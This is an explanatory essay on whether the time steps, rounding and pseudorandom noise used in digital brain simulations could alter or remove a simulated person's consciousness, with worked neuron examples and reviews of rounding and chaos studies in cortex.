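# Time steps, rounding and noise: could numerical approximation cost a simulated brain its consciousness?

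## What does a digital computer change when it simulates a brain?

A simulated brain is a computer model that calculates the activity of a brain's neurons and connections from moment to moment. Suppose a scan has captured one person's brain without error, including every neuron, every synapse (the contact at which one neuron acts on another) and the strength of every connection. A computer then runs this brain in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. The voltage across each neuron's membrane changed smoothly in the original brain, but in the simulation it changes only once per step, ten thousand times per simulated second, and the computer rounds each value to fit its memory. If everything else is right, could this difference in the arithmetic remove or alter the person's consciousness?

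Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, distinguished simulation from emulation, and the field still uses their distinction. A simulation need only match a system's outward results, while an emulation reproduces the internal causes of those results at some chosen level of description. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, give the example of a language model that has learned from someone's diary. It can imitate the diarist's style, but if a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. An emulation would contain the memory trace itself. Nobody can run the experiment yet because the perfectly scanned brain is an emulation, and nothing like it exists. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, lists the minimum ingredients as a wiring diagram, certain non-neuronal cells and hormones,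 accurate neural activity, and connections that change with use, and finds no model that has them all.

### How a neuron fires, and how a computer calculates it

Signals from other neurons push a neuron's voltage up or down. If the voltage climbs high enough, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels to its synapses, and the voltage falls back. The leaky integrate-and-fire model keeps only this much of the biology. Its equation is

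τ dV/dt = V∞ − V

Here V is the voltage, dV/dt is its rate of change, and V∞ is the level at which V would settle if the input stayed at its present value. The time constant τ is the time V would then take to cover about 63% of the distance to V∞. The model also specifies that when V passes a threshold, the neuron fires and V returns to a reset value, where it stays for a short refractory period.

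Shiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built a model of the whole fruit fly brain out of such neurons, and most later fly models are based on it. Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, give its settings: τ is 20 milliseconds, the threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, the refractory period lasts 2.2 milliseconds, and a spike takes 1.8 milliseconds to reach its targets. The equation can be solved exactly for a neuron that starts at rest and whose input would eventually raise its voltage by 10 millivolts. Its voltage crosses the threshold after 24.08 milliseconds.

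In a network, V∞ shifts whenever a spike arrives, so the computer works forward in small steps instead. The simplest method, forward Euler, assumes that the rate of change at the start of a step holds until the end. For the neuron above, a step of 0.1 milliseconds moves the voltage by 0.1/20 of the remaining distance to V∞, or 0.05 millivolts. The true change is 0.049875 millivolts, because the rate falls slightly as the voltage rises.

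One cycle of the whole simulation then runs like this:

1. The computer reads each neuron's stored voltage and its present synaptic input.
2. It computes how far the voltage moves in the next 0.1 milliseconds.
3. It rounds the result to a number that its memory can hold.
4. It stores the new voltage over the old one or, if the voltage has passed the threshold, records a spike and stores the reset value.
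5. It delivers the spikes. For every neuron that fired it looks up the targets and, once the transmission delay has run out, adds the strength of each connection to the target's input.

In *FPGAFly*, Ye (2026) describes this arithmetic for a model of the male fly's central nervous system, with 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections on one programmable chip. The chip multiplies the distance between a neuron's voltage and its target by 1,307, divides by 262,144 and rounds to a whole number of units. The model stores the threshold as 896 units, which makes 128 units to the millivolt if it keeps the usual fly threshold. When the voltage is within 100 units of its target and no synaptic input is acting, the computed change is less than half a unit and rounds to zero. The voltage therefore stops short of its target by about a ninth of the distance from rest to threshold, whereas under the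 original equation it would keep moving closer indefinitely.

The order in which spikes arrive can also change the result, because Ye's chip adds them to a neuron one at a time and fits the sum back into the storage format after each addition. The chip therefore delivers spikes in order of the sending neuron's identification number, which neurons in a brain don't have.

### Four departures from biology

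The first change is that time advances in discrete steps instead of continuously. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, a spike that the equation places at 24.08 milliseconds lands at 24.1, and two events within one step count as simultaneous. Delays are also rounded to whole numbers of steps. At 0.1 milliseconds this doesn't alter the fly model's delays, since 1.8 and 2.2 milliseconds are exactly 18 and 22 steps. But Wang and colleagues also ran their version with 1-millisecond steps for speed, which made the transmission delay and the refractory period both 2 steps.

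Computers have finite precision, so they would have to round numbers even if the time step were arbitrarily short. Most scientific programs use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits whatever the size of the quantity. Specialised chips often use fixed-point numbers, which are evenly spaced between a minimum and a maximum. Fixed-point numbers can introduce errors when the spacing is too wide or when a quantity falls outside the range.

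Living neurons are noisy. A synapse sometimes fails to release its transmitter, and the channels in a neuron's membrane open and close partly by chance. The integrate-and-fire equation above is deterministic, so the same starting state and input always produce the same spikes. A programmer who wants noise has to add it, and a digital computer usually supplies it as pseudorandom numbers. These pass tests of randomness, but a deterministic rule generates them from a starting value called the seed, so reusing the seed reproduces the same noise.

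Some processes in the brain are continuous in space as well as time. Signalling molecules diffuse through the fluid between cells, and the currents of active neurons create weak electric fields that reach neighbouring cells. A program can divide the space into small compartments and give each a single value, or it can leave the process out. Integrate-and-fire models treat the whole neuron as a single point. More detailed models use compartments to represent the neuron's shape. A worked example in Neulite's *Tutorial 1*, which documents a simulator for detailed neurons, divides one mouse cell into 3,682 compartments. Zanichelli and colleagues list diffusion between cells among the things that might "perhaps" also be necessary for a faithful emulation, and they think experiments should settle the question.

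### Numerical error and model error

Numerical error is the difference between what the model's equations imply and what the computer calculates, such as the gap between 0.05 and 0.049875 millivolts. Model error is the difference between the equations and the real brain. In NEURON, a standard simulator of detailed neurons, the default stepping method is accurate to first order in time, so halving the time step roughly halves the numerical error. A shorter step does not reduce model error, such as the error from omitting an ion channel from the equations.

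Existing models have a great deal of model error. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a version of the Shiu model that steers a simulated body. The company says this version lacks, among other things, the branching shape of neurons, the variety of their ion channels, hormonal changes and most learning. Neulite's *Specifications and Limitations* states that the simulator replaces each neuron's real axon with a simplified artificial one. The opening case is useful because its scanned brain is stipulated to have none of these faults, so anything that goes wrong with it must come from the numerical treatment.

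The line between numerical error and model error is less clear for two of the departures. If the equations contain a random term and the computer fills it with pseudorandom numbers, any resulting discrepancy is numerical, but if the programmer drops the term, this is strictly model error because the equations no longer describe the brain. Similarly, a program may approximate diffusion and electric fields on a grid, which introduces numerical error, or ignore them, which is model error. Both departures still belong to the present problem, because someone with a perfect map of the neurons and connections would still have to make these choices when writing the program.

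### What current simulations use

A time step of 0.1 milliseconds is close to standard. The Shiu model uses it in its original software, Ye uses it, and Wang and colleagues use it in their more careful runs. Neulite's *Configuration* also lists it as the default, though users can choose another value. University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) describes the mouse cortex that Neulite simulated on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, with some nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 regions. Neulite's developers used a shorter step of 0.025 milliseconds for a published comparison with an established simulator. Eon's fly has a second, far coarser step in addition to the neural one. Its brain and body exchange signals only every 15 milliseconds, which the company concedes may be too slow for some behaviours.

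In the largest run, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026, *CerebroSim*) simulated 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons and 100 trillion synapses on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. They don't report the length of the time step or the number format of the neurons' states, but they give an average spike delay of 75.7 steps. At the usual step of 0.1 milliseconds, that would be 7.6 milliseconds, which is believable for signals crossing a human brain.

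Number formats vary more than time steps. The original fly software uses floating point. Wang and colleagues moved the model to Intel's Loihi 2 chips, which use fixed point, and stored each connection strength in 9 bits, which can only hold values from −256 to 255. The fly's connection strengths range from −2,405 to 1,897, so the strongest connections lost most of their strength. Ye reduced each neuron's entire state (its voltage, synaptic input and refractory countdown) from 41 bits to 24.

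Noise gets the least attention. In Wang and colleagues' test, the only randomness was in the stimulus, which sent pseudorandom spikes at 150 per second into about 20 sugar-sensing neurons. Ye's model has a constant background drive, and Neulite by default accepts only constant current as input. In both fly models, every arriving spike has its full, fixed effect unless the receiving neuron is in its refractory period, and no synapse fails by chance. Feng and colleagues do give their neurons independent random background input. Their program can also use pseudorandom numbers to regenerate a neuron's synapses from a seed each time the neuron fires, instead of storing them. This works because the model draws its connections from statistical distributions, which the team fitted to brain imaging, and the connections never change. A scanned person's synapses would have no such seed, so the computer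 would have to store each one.

A simulation's size is therefore not a measure of how closely it matches a real brain. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, a leader of the mouse cortex project, cautioned in GeekWire that a successful run proves only that the computation is feasible, and that biological realism would take much more experimental data and model building.

### Different spikes, same kind of activity

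A system's trajectory is the exact sequence of states it passes through. Chaos is deterministic behaviour in which tiny differences between two states grow exponentially until their trajectories are unrelated. Sandberg and Bostrom cite work showing that three neurons are enough to produce it. The brain may be chaotic too, since cortex seems very sensitive to small changes. If it is, rounding a single voltage could eventually alter every later spike.

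Even a chaotic system is limited in what it can do. An attractor is the set of states that a system's trajectories settle into and stay within. For a pendulum with friction, it is a single state, hanging still. For a chaotic system, it is a bounded region in which the trajectory wanders without repeating itself. Weather behaves roughly like this. A small disturbance can change whether it rains in Oslo on a given day next month, but it will not give Norway a desert climate.

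A dynamical regime is the kind of activity a network shows, such as irregular firing, synchronous bursts or silence, regardless of its exact trajectory. Feng and colleagues plotted spikes from 5,638 neurons in their human model under normal and epileptic conditions. The spikes spread evenly over time in the normal condition but clustered and fluctuated in the epileptic one.

Ye's chip shows that changing the number format can alter a simulation's trajectory while largely preserving its regime. With the compressed 24-digit format, only about 42% of spikes exactly matched those of the 41-digit version, but population activity in 5-millisecond bins correlated at 0.99 or better, and average firing rates differed by less than a quarter of a spike per second. Another 24-digit format, which allocated the digits differently, suppressed 62.6% of the spikes, and the correlation never rose above 0.41,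 so the number of digits alone did not decide the outcome. The test compares one digital approximation with another, not with a fly. The divergence also doesn't prove chaos, because the two formats keep treating out-of-range values differently throughout the run.

### Three questions about consciousness

Whether any of this matters for consciousness depends on what consciousness requires. Computational functionalism is the view that performing the right computations is sufficient for consciousness, whether in neurons or in silicon. The view does not by itself specify which computations those are or how precisely they must be performed. Catherine Liang, a doctoral student at MIT, says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that emulation may become a reality if consciousness depends mainly on the brain's functional organisation, but that the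 level of detail required is "the open question".

Biological naturalism is the view that consciousness depends on properties of living systems that computation alone does not supply. The philosopher John Searle, who named the view, pointed out that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. On most versions of this view, even an infinitely precise simulation would lack the required property. The exception is a version on which that property is continuous physical change, which makes the simulation's time steps central to the objection.

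Numerical error could affect the course of a simulated life, the character of the person's experience, or whether there is any experience at all. The course of the life is the easiest to disturb. In a chaotic brain, a different rounding rule might lead the person to take another seat on a train and marry someone else, but that alone would be no reason to think either version unconscious. Changing the character of experience would presumably take a more systematic error, such as persistently high firing rates in one region, somewhat as a drug can dull pain or distort colour without causing unconsciousness. For experience to vanish, the error would have to remove something that consciousness needs. A functionalist might expect this if the network fell silent or entered something like a generalised seizure, in which patients lose awareness although their neurons keep firing. Someone who thinks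 consciousness needs continuous change would expect there to be no experience from the first time step, even if every spike were correct.

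## How large are the errors in one simulated neuron?

The simplest place to measure numerical error is a single neuron under steady input, because its equation has an exact solution to compare with. Take a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with a time constant τ of 20 milliseconds. Its voltage starts at −65 millivolts and its threshold is −50. A constant input current would eventually bring the voltage to V∞ = −48 if the threshold did not intervene. The gap between V and V∞ starts at 17 millivolts and shrinks exponentially:

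V(t) = −48 − 17 e^(−t/20)

The neuron fires when the gap has fallen to 2 millivolts, at t = 20 ln(17/2) ≈ 42.80 milliseconds.

### Errors from the time step

Forward Euler removes a fixed fraction h/τ of the gap in each step of length h. With 0.1-millisecond steps, the fraction is 0.005, so the gap after n steps is 17 × 0.995ⁿ millivolts. It first drops below 2 millivolts on step 427, so the simulated neuron fires at 42.7 milliseconds, 0.1 milliseconds early. With 1-millisecond steps, the gap shrinks by 5% per step, and the neuron fires on step 42, at 42 milliseconds.

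The spikes come early because each Euler step overshoots slightly. The first 0.1-millisecond step raises the voltage by 0.085 millivolts, about 0.0002 millivolts too much. A first step of 1 millisecond overshoots by about 0.02 millivolts, a hundred times as much, because the overshoot in one step grows with the square of the step length. But the simulation then takes a tenth as many steps, so the total error is about ten times larger.

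When the true voltage reaches the threshold, the voltage in the simulation with 0.1-millisecond time steps is about 0.01 millivolts too high. This causes a timing error of a tenth of a millisecond because the voltage is climbing slowly, at 0.1 millivolts per millisecond. The same voltage error would cause a much smaller timing error if a strong input drove the neuron quickly through its threshold. Neurons that barely reach threshold are therefore the most sensitive to small numerical errors.

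### Exact integration and interpolated spikes

A program doesn't need to approximate the voltage in this equation. While the input is constant, the gap shrinks in each step by a factor of exactly e^(−h/τ), which the program can calculate once and reuse. For a step of 0.1 milliseconds the factor is 0.9950125, while Euler's method uses 0.995. *Exact Subthreshold Integration with Continuous Spike Times in Discrete-Time Neural Network Simulations* (Morrison, Straube and colleagues, 2007) applied this method, known as exact integration, to neurons whose voltage and synaptic currents obey linear equations. The method gives the right voltage at the end of every step, however long the step is. Models with voltage-dependent ion channels have nonlinear equations, so simulations of detailed neurons still have to approximate.

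Even when the voltages are exact, the spike times may not be, because a program that checks the threshold only at the end of each step registers a spike up to one step late. The worked neuron crosses its threshold at 42.80132 milliseconds (the true time in the table below), so a program with 0.1-millisecond steps registers the spike at 42.9. This error is about as large as Euler's, but in the opposite direction. Interpolation reduces the delay by drawing a straight line between the voltages before and after the crossing and recording the time at which the line meets the threshold.

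| Method | Spike time with 1 ms steps | Spike time with 0.1 ms steps |
|---|---|---|
| Forward Euler | 42 ms (0.80 early) | 42.7 ms (0.10 early) |
| Exact integration, spikes at step ends | 43 ms (0.20 late) | 42.9 ms (0.10 late) |
| Exact integration, interpolated spikes | 42.805 ms (0.004 late) | 42.80133 ms (0.000003 late) |

Morrison and colleagues derived a bound for the error that remains after linear interpolation. For the worked neuron it is about h²/160 milliseconds, so a step ten times shorter reduces the largest possible error a hundredfold. They also tested a neuron that received about 16,000 irregularly timed input spikes per second. With a more elaborate interpolation, the typical timing error fell to about 10⁻¹⁴ milliseconds, close to the limit of 64-bit numbers. This accuracy also required the program to process each incoming spike at its precise time. If it moved incoming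 spikes to the end of a step, the voltage error again shrank only in proportion to h.

The extra precision can even save time. In a network of 12,800 neurons, Morrison and colleagues found that the interpolating program was faster whenever they required timing errors below 0.023 milliseconds, because it could take longer steps. They also warned that longer steps make it more likely that a neuron's voltage will rise above the threshold and fall back within a single step, so that a program that checks the voltage only at the end of the step misses the spike.

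Many large simulations still assign spikes to whole time steps. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, which modelled one square millimetre of cortex with 77,169 neurons. They used exact integration, 0.1-millisecond steps and 32-bit numbers. With these settings, the step size rather than the voltage calculation limits how precisely each neuron's spikes are timed.

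### Rounding compared with thermal noise

The computer also rounds the voltage after every step. *Effects of round-to-nearest and stochastic rounding in the numerical solution* (Croci and Giles, 2020) lists 24 significant binary digits for the standard 32-bit floating-point format and 11 for the 16-bit one. Near −60 millivolts, the gap between neighbouring numbers is therefore about 4 nanovolts in the 32-bit format and about 31 microvolts in the 16-bit one.

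The random motion of charges at body temperature makes a living neuron's voltage fluctuate by more than a few nanovolts. The standard deviation of this thermal noise is √(kT/C), where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and C is the membrane's capacitance, its capacity to store charge. For a cell of 100 picofarads at 310 kelvin, that is about 6.5 microvolts. Singh and Levy (2017), in *A consensus layer V pyramidal neuron can sustain interpulse-interval coding*, calculated 4.22 microvolts for a cortical neuron of 240 picofarads. In their model, thermal noise was the weakest of three noise sources, behind the chance opening of sodium channels and the irregular arrival of synaptic input.

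The spacing between 32-bit numbers is about 1,700 times smaller than the thermal noise of the 100-picofarad cell, while the 16-bit spacing is nearly five times larger than the noise. The 16-bit format still has about 460 values between the example neuron's starting voltage and its threshold, which might seem enough to determine whether the neuron fires.

### How rounding can silence a neuron

Suppose a program simulates the worked neuron with 0.1-millisecond Euler steps, stores its voltage as a 16-bit floating-point number, and always rounds to the nearest storable value. At −60 millivolts, each step should raise the voltage by 0.06 millivolts. This is almost twice the gap between storable values, so the voltage climbs at about the right speed. But the rises shrink as the voltage approaches V∞. Once a rise is smaller than half the gap (0.0156 millivolts), rounding discards it, as on Ye's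 fly-brain chip.

Each rise is 0.005 times the remaining gap, so it shrinks to 0.0156 millivolts when the gap is about 3.1 millivolts and the voltage is near −51.1 millivolts. The next step starts from the same voltage and calculates the same rise, which rounding removes again. The voltage therefore stalls after about 32 milliseconds and stays 1.1 millivolts below the neuron's threshold for as long as the input lasts. Under the original equation, the neuron would fire about 23 times per second if each spike reset it to −65 millivolts.

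Shorter steps make the rounding error worse because they divide the same climb in voltage into smaller rises. At −65 millivolts, adjacent 16-bit values are 1/16 of a millivolt apart, so rounding discards any rise below about 0.031 millivolts. With 0.01-millisecond steps, the first rise is only 0.0085 millivolts, so the voltage never leaves its starting value. The neuron fires normally with 1-millisecond steps.

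Croci and Giles analysed the same problem in the heat equation, whose solutions also settle towards a steady state. They showed that with rounding to nearest, the calculation always stalls if the time step h is short enough. Until it stalls, the accumulated rounding error can grow in proportion to 1/h. Shortening the step therefore reduces the Euler error but increases the possible rounding error, and past some point it makes the simulation less accurate.

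With 32-bit numbers, the neuron in the worked example would stall below its threshold only if the steps were shorter than about 20 nanoseconds, some 5,000 times shorter than usual. Even with 16-bit numbers, a programmer can prevent the stall by storing the voltage as a distance above −65 millivolts. Floating-point numbers are more closely spaced near zero, so just below the threshold, which is 15 millivolts on the new scale, the spacing is less than 0.008 millivolts, and the required rise of 0.01 millivolts survives rounding.

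Storing values in 16 bits does not always cause trouble in practice. *Spark* (2026) describes a simulator that uses 16-bit floating-point numbers by default. Its developers drove several types of neuron with a fluctuating current for one second, and the spike trains were very similar to those from Brian2, an established simulator, running at 32 bits. This may be partly because a fluctuating current keeps changing the size of the voltage updates, whereas under a constant current the stalled neuron can lose the same update indefinitely.

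### Stochastic rounding

A more general remedy is stochastic rounding, in which the computer rounds up or down at random, with the nearer storable number more likely. If a value lies 30% of the way from one storable number to the next, the computer rounds it up with probability 0.3 and down with probability 0.7, so the average result equals the original value.

At −51.1 millivolts, where the neuron in the worked example stalled, each rise is half the spacing. Stochastic rounding discards the rise about half the time and raises the voltage by a full spacing the rest of the time. Near the threshold, the rise is 0.01 millivolts, or 32% of the spacing, so the voltage still goes up on about one step in three, and the neuron now reaches its threshold. However, the random rounding makes the spike times vary, with a standard deviation of a little over a millisecond by a rough calculation.

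Hopkins, Mikaitis and colleagues (2019), in *Stochastic rounding and reduced-precision fixed-point arithmetic for solving neural ordinary differential equations*, tested rounding rules on SpiNNaker, a computer built to simulate spiking networks. They simulated the Izhikevich neuron, a two-variable model that can reproduce several firing patterns, in 0.1-millisecond steps under a constant current. They measured how early or late its 650th spike came compared with the same stepping method run with 64-bit floating-point numbers, which separated errors in the arithmetic from errors in the method.

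The 32-bit tests combined two neuron types with four stepping methods, and the 16-bit tests used two of those methods. The table gives the range of timing errors, whether early or late. Rounding down means the computer cuts off the surplus digits.

| Rounding rule | 32-bit fixed point, 8 tests | 16-bit fixed point, 4 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Down | 10 to 356 ms | 2,391 to 22,786 ms |
| To nearest | 1.9 to 68 ms | No spikes in 2 tests, 686 to 893 ms in the others |
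| Stochastic (average over runs) | 0.8 to 4.4 ms | 363 to 889 ms |

At 32 bits, stochastic rounding was more accurate than ordinary floating-point numbers of the same length, whose errors ranged from 3 to 30 milliseconds. Hopkins and colleagues think the two 16-bit neurons were silent because the result of a calculation became too small to store, so the main variable stopped receiving updates. Something similar happened to the worked neuron. Stochastic rounding made the silent neurons fire, but hundreds of milliseconds late, so it can't fully make up for having too few digits.

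The method requires fairly little extra computation. Six random bits per rounding worked as well as 15 or 32, though one neuron type became much less accurate with four or fewer. In an early benchmark, stochastic rounding took about 30% longer than rounding to nearest. Hopkins and colleagues also tried dither, a technique from digital audio that adds a small amount of noise to the input. It requires only one random number per step, rather than one for every multiplication. Even the smallest amount of dither improved the timing of the 32-bit floating-point neurons in every test, but it was less reliable than stochastic rounding across the other number formats.

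### Biased and unbiased errors

Stochastic rounding can make a larger error on a single step than rounding to nearest, because it sometimes picks the more distant number. It does better over many steps because its errors are unbiased, meaning they average zero. If each step adds a biased error with average b, the total after n steps is about nb. Independent errors of typical size s that average zero partly cancel, so their total grows only as s√n. One simulated minute contains 600,000 steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so the biased errors would add up to about 600,000 times b, and the unbiased errors to about 775 times s.

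In a leaky neuron the voltage error does not keep growing like this, because the leak pulls the voltage back towards V∞ and erases old errors within a few time constants. Timing errors last longer under a steady current, because each interval between spikes begins when the previous one ends. Euler's method makes every interval in the worked neuron about 0.1 milliseconds too short, so the errors add up. If each spike reset the voltage to −65 millivolts, the 650th spike would come about 66 milliseconds early, but the firing rate would be wrong by only 0.25%, or about 2% with 1-millisecond steps.

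Hopkins and colleagues saw both patterns. With stochastic rounding, the timing errors behaved like a random walk, and their standard deviation at the 650th spike was only about 2 to 3 milliseconds at 32 bits. With rounding down, the spikes of one neuron type drifted steadily earlier, by 131 to 356 milliseconds. The team had already found another source of bias. The compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions, cut off surplus digits when it stored constants such as 0.04, so they were slightly too small in every step. Rounding these constants correctly removed much of the timing error the team had reported earlier.

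A constant current is a severe test, however. When Hopkins and colleagues used an input that rose suddenly and then decayed, roughly as the current from a synapse does, the arithmetic errors were negligible under every rounding rule. Neurons in a working brain mostly receive changing input like this, which can reset the timing before a small bias builds up.

Rounding to nearest is harder to classify. Its errors often nearly cancel, because the exact results fall sometimes above and sometimes below the nearest storable number. In the stalled neuron, though, every error is downward and cancels the whole rise in voltage. Thermal noise of the same size would push the voltage up as often as down, so it could not hold the neuron below its threshold like this. A programmer therefore can't judge whether 16-bit storage is safe by comparing 31 microvolts with 6.5.

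The effect of rounding also depends on which quantity the computer rounds. Schöfmann and colleagues stored connection strengths as 16-bit numbers with stochastic rounding, and the firing statistics of their cortical model still agreed with those of an established simulator. The computer needs to round a fixed connection strength only once, by at most about 0.05% if it picks the nearest number, but it rounds a voltage ten thousand times per simulated second.

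Connections that learn are more like voltages, because they change through many small updates. Hopkins and colleagues cite experiments with artificial neural networks in which training began to fail below 12 bits, since most updates were too small to register. Probabilistic rounding let the networks learn well with as few as 4 bits. A simulated brain that rounded the strengths of its synapses to the nearest coarse value could have the right learning rule and fire normally, yet form few new memories.

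## Do brains amplify small errors?

In a single leaky neuron under changing input, a small voltage error fades within a few time constants. In a network, the error can persist because a neuron either fires or doesn't. Suppose a neuron's voltage is one microvolt higher in one run of a simulation than in another. If only the higher voltage reaches the threshold, the neuron spikes in one run but not the other, and every neuron it sends spikes to gets different input in the two runs.

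The Lyapunov exponent is the rate at which such a difference grows. If two runs start a tiny distance δ₀ apart, their distance after a time t is roughly

δ(t) = δ₀ e^(λt)

where λ is the exponent. A positive exponent is the usual mark of chaos, while a negative one means that the two runs converge. A large network has many exponents, one for each independent direction in which its state can vary, and the largest sets the pace because that part of the difference soon outgrows the rest. The formula only holds while the difference is small. Growth stops once the two runs are as far apart as two unrelated stretches of activity on the same attractor.

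### How much time extra digits buy

Suppose that differences grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, every 10 milliseconds, so that λ is 100 per second. The table shows how long various starting differences would take to reach 10 millivolts, which is two-thirds of the gap between the starting voltage and the threshold in the example neuron above.

| Source of the starting difference | Size | Time to reach 10 mV |
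|---|---|---|
| Spacing of 16-bit numbers | 0.03 mV | 0.06 s |
| Thermal noise in a 100-picofarad cell | 0.0065 mV | 0.07 s |
| First Euler step of 0.1 ms | 0.0002 mV | 0.11 s |
| Spacing of 32-bit numbers | 0.000004 mV | 0.15 s |
| Spacing of 64-bit numbers | 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ mV | 0.35 s |

A 64-bit number has 29 more significant binary digits than a 32-bit one, and each extra digit delays the divergence by about 7 milliseconds. To stay on the exact trajectory, the computer would need about 8,700 binary digits per number for one minute and about 520,000 for an hour. Extra precision therefore only delays divergence. In a simulation with 0.1-millisecond Euler steps, extra precision would not delay divergence much, because the error from the time step reaches 10 millivolts before the rounding error does.

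The growth rate is an assumption. If differences took 100 milliseconds to grow by a factor of e, every time in the table would be ten times longer, but even the 64-bit simulation would still lose its trajectory after 3.5 seconds. The conclusion changes only if the exponent is zero or negative, so it depends on whether real neural networks amplify small differences at all.

### One extra spike in a rat's cortex

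In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) looked for this amplification in the barrel cortex of anaesthetised rats, the region that processes touch from the whiskers. They estimated that one extra spike in one neuron causes about 28 extra spikes among the neurons it contacts.

London and colleagues estimated the 28 extra spikes indirectly. They injected tiny pulses of current, shaped like the currents that synapses produce, into single neurons and measured how often a pulse made the neuron fire within 5 milliseconds when it otherwise wouldn't have. From this, they calculated that one average synaptic input has a 1.9% chance of causing an extra spike. A neuron in this region contacts about 1,500 others, and 1,500 × 0.019 is about 28. The uncertainty is large (plus or minus 13), but even the low end is far above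 one.

The extra spikes also excite inhibitory neurons, which prevent other spikes, and extra excitatory and inhibitory inputs to the same neuron partly cancel. Without these limits, if each extra spike caused 28 more, there would be 17 million after five rounds. Eventually the disturbed network has as many missing spikes as added ones, so its overall activity is about normal, although different neurons are firing.

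A second experiment tested the estimate. The team triggered 13,000 single spikes across ten neurons, one neuron at a time, while a probe recorded the surrounding cells. The calculation predicted that the average neighbour's firing rate would rise by 0.04 to 0.08 spikes per second in the first 10 to 20 milliseconds. The measured rise was 0.03 to 0.065.

London and colleagues inferred that the cortex is very noisy. They calculated that the amplified differences make each neuron's voltage vary by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts for reasons unrelated to any stimulus. A neuron could still fire at a precise moment if its voltage rose so fast that these fluctuations barely affected the timing, but rises steep enough for 1-millisecond precision occurred only about once every three hours per neuron. They concluded that this part of the brain probably carries information in the average firing rates of many neurons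 rather than in the timing of single spikes. They limited this conclusion to slowly varying stimuli and higher-order processing, since other experiments had found millisecond precision just after rapid stimuli. They also noted that anaesthesia might have made steep voltage rises rarer than they are in awake animals.

### Restarting a simulated piece of cortex

Researchers can return a simulated cortex to an earlier state and run it again, which they can't do with a living one. In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019) used a detailed model of a small block of cortex from a two-week-old rat, with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. Each synapse in the model sometimes fails to release transmitter when a spike arrives, and sometimes releases it spontaneously. Some inhibitory neurons also have potassium channels that open and close at random,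 and every neuron receives a weak noisy current.

The team ran the model, saved its complete state, and restarted it twice with different seeds for the random numbers. The two runs began with identical voltages and histories, and only the noise differed. Within 20 milliseconds, the average difference between a neuron's voltages in the two runs had passed half of its final value. A slight resemblance remained detectable for about 400 milliseconds. Results were similar across 40 saved states, and the runs diverged at almost the same speed when the team surrounded the block with six others, for a total of about 220,000 neurons.

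This divergence could have come entirely from the noise, with no amplification by the network. To test this, Nolte and colleagues gave both runs the same random numbers and added a single spike to one neuron in one run. The runs still diverged rapidly, though more slowly than with independent noise. But an extra spike at a synapse uses up a random number and so changes the outcome for later spikes there. The team therefore repeated the test with synapses that used no random numbers, and the runs diverged in much the same way.

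They also tried a far smaller disturbance, a current of 1 picoampere into every neuron for 0.1 milliseconds. In a cell of 100 picofarads, this would move the voltage by about 1 microvolt, which is less than thermal noise. The current was close to the smallest that the NEURON simulator could resolve, and most of the spikes that moved shifted by less than 0.05 milliseconds. Yet voltages across the whole block eventually differed about as much as they did with all the noise switched on. This is the nearest thing to a direct test of numerical error in a realistic network, because the disturbance was about as small as the simulator's own inaccuracy.

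This amplification depended on the connections between neurons. Nolte and colleagues disconnected the model's neurons and fed each one a recording of the spikes it had received in an earlier run, so that a change in one neuron could not spread to the others. An extra spike or a tiny current then caused only a small disturbance that soon faded.

With only synaptic failures switched on, the runs diverged almost as fast as with every noise source active. They diverged much more slowly with only random ion channels or only the noisy current. The team estimated that any other kind of noise would have to move a neuron's voltage by about 1 millivolt to add noticeably to the effect of synaptic noise. But the noise source had little effect on how far apart the runs ended up.

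Sensory input made the model more reliable. The team stimulated it with spikes recorded from the thalamus, which relays touch signals to the cortex, while an experimenter moved a rat's whiskers. When the input was the same on every trial, some neurons fired at almost exactly the same times, despite independent synaptic noise. Thalamic fibres supplied at most 7% of the connections to the neurons in this analysis. Most of those neurons became much less reliable when the team disabled the connections within the cortex, so the network that amplified noise between stimuli also helped to spread a reliable response.

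When the team restarted the model in the middle of a stimulus, the two runs diverged as quickly as before, and remained only as similar as any two runs with that stimulus would be. *Chaos and reliability in balanced spiking networks with temporal drive* (2012) describes the same combination of divergence and similarity in simpler models, where individual neurons have periods of precise timing even though the network as a whole has positive Lyapunov exponents.

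### Single neurons in awake mice

In *Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex* (2025), Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues studied awake mice, whereas London's rats were anaesthetised and Nolte's cortex was a model. They gave some neurons in the visual cortex a light-sensitive protein, then aimed a laser at one neuron at a time for 100 milliseconds to make it fire. With a microscope, they tracked the activity of 100 to 300 neighbours using a fluorescent protein that brightens when a neuron is active.

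The analysis covered 54 target neurons in six mice, with 100 to 150 repetitions for most of them. Within 132 milliseconds, about 15% of the neighbours fired more than before and fewer than 1% fired less. At the team's threshold, chance alone would put about 2.5% in each group, although decreases are hard to detect in neurons that rarely fire. Earlier work had estimated that a spike in such a neuron influences fewer than 1% of the cells nearby.

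The effect was specific enough that a computer program, given the activity of the other neurons, could identify the stimulated neuron from up to ten candidates about 60% of the time. The effect was also brief, and this accuracy fell quickly once the light went off. The response grew roughly as the number of triggered spikes to the power 0.3, so doubling the spikes raised it by about a quarter. Ribeiro and colleagues reproduced this in a model close to a critical point, where each spike leads on average to about one more and activity neither dies out quickly nor grows out of control.

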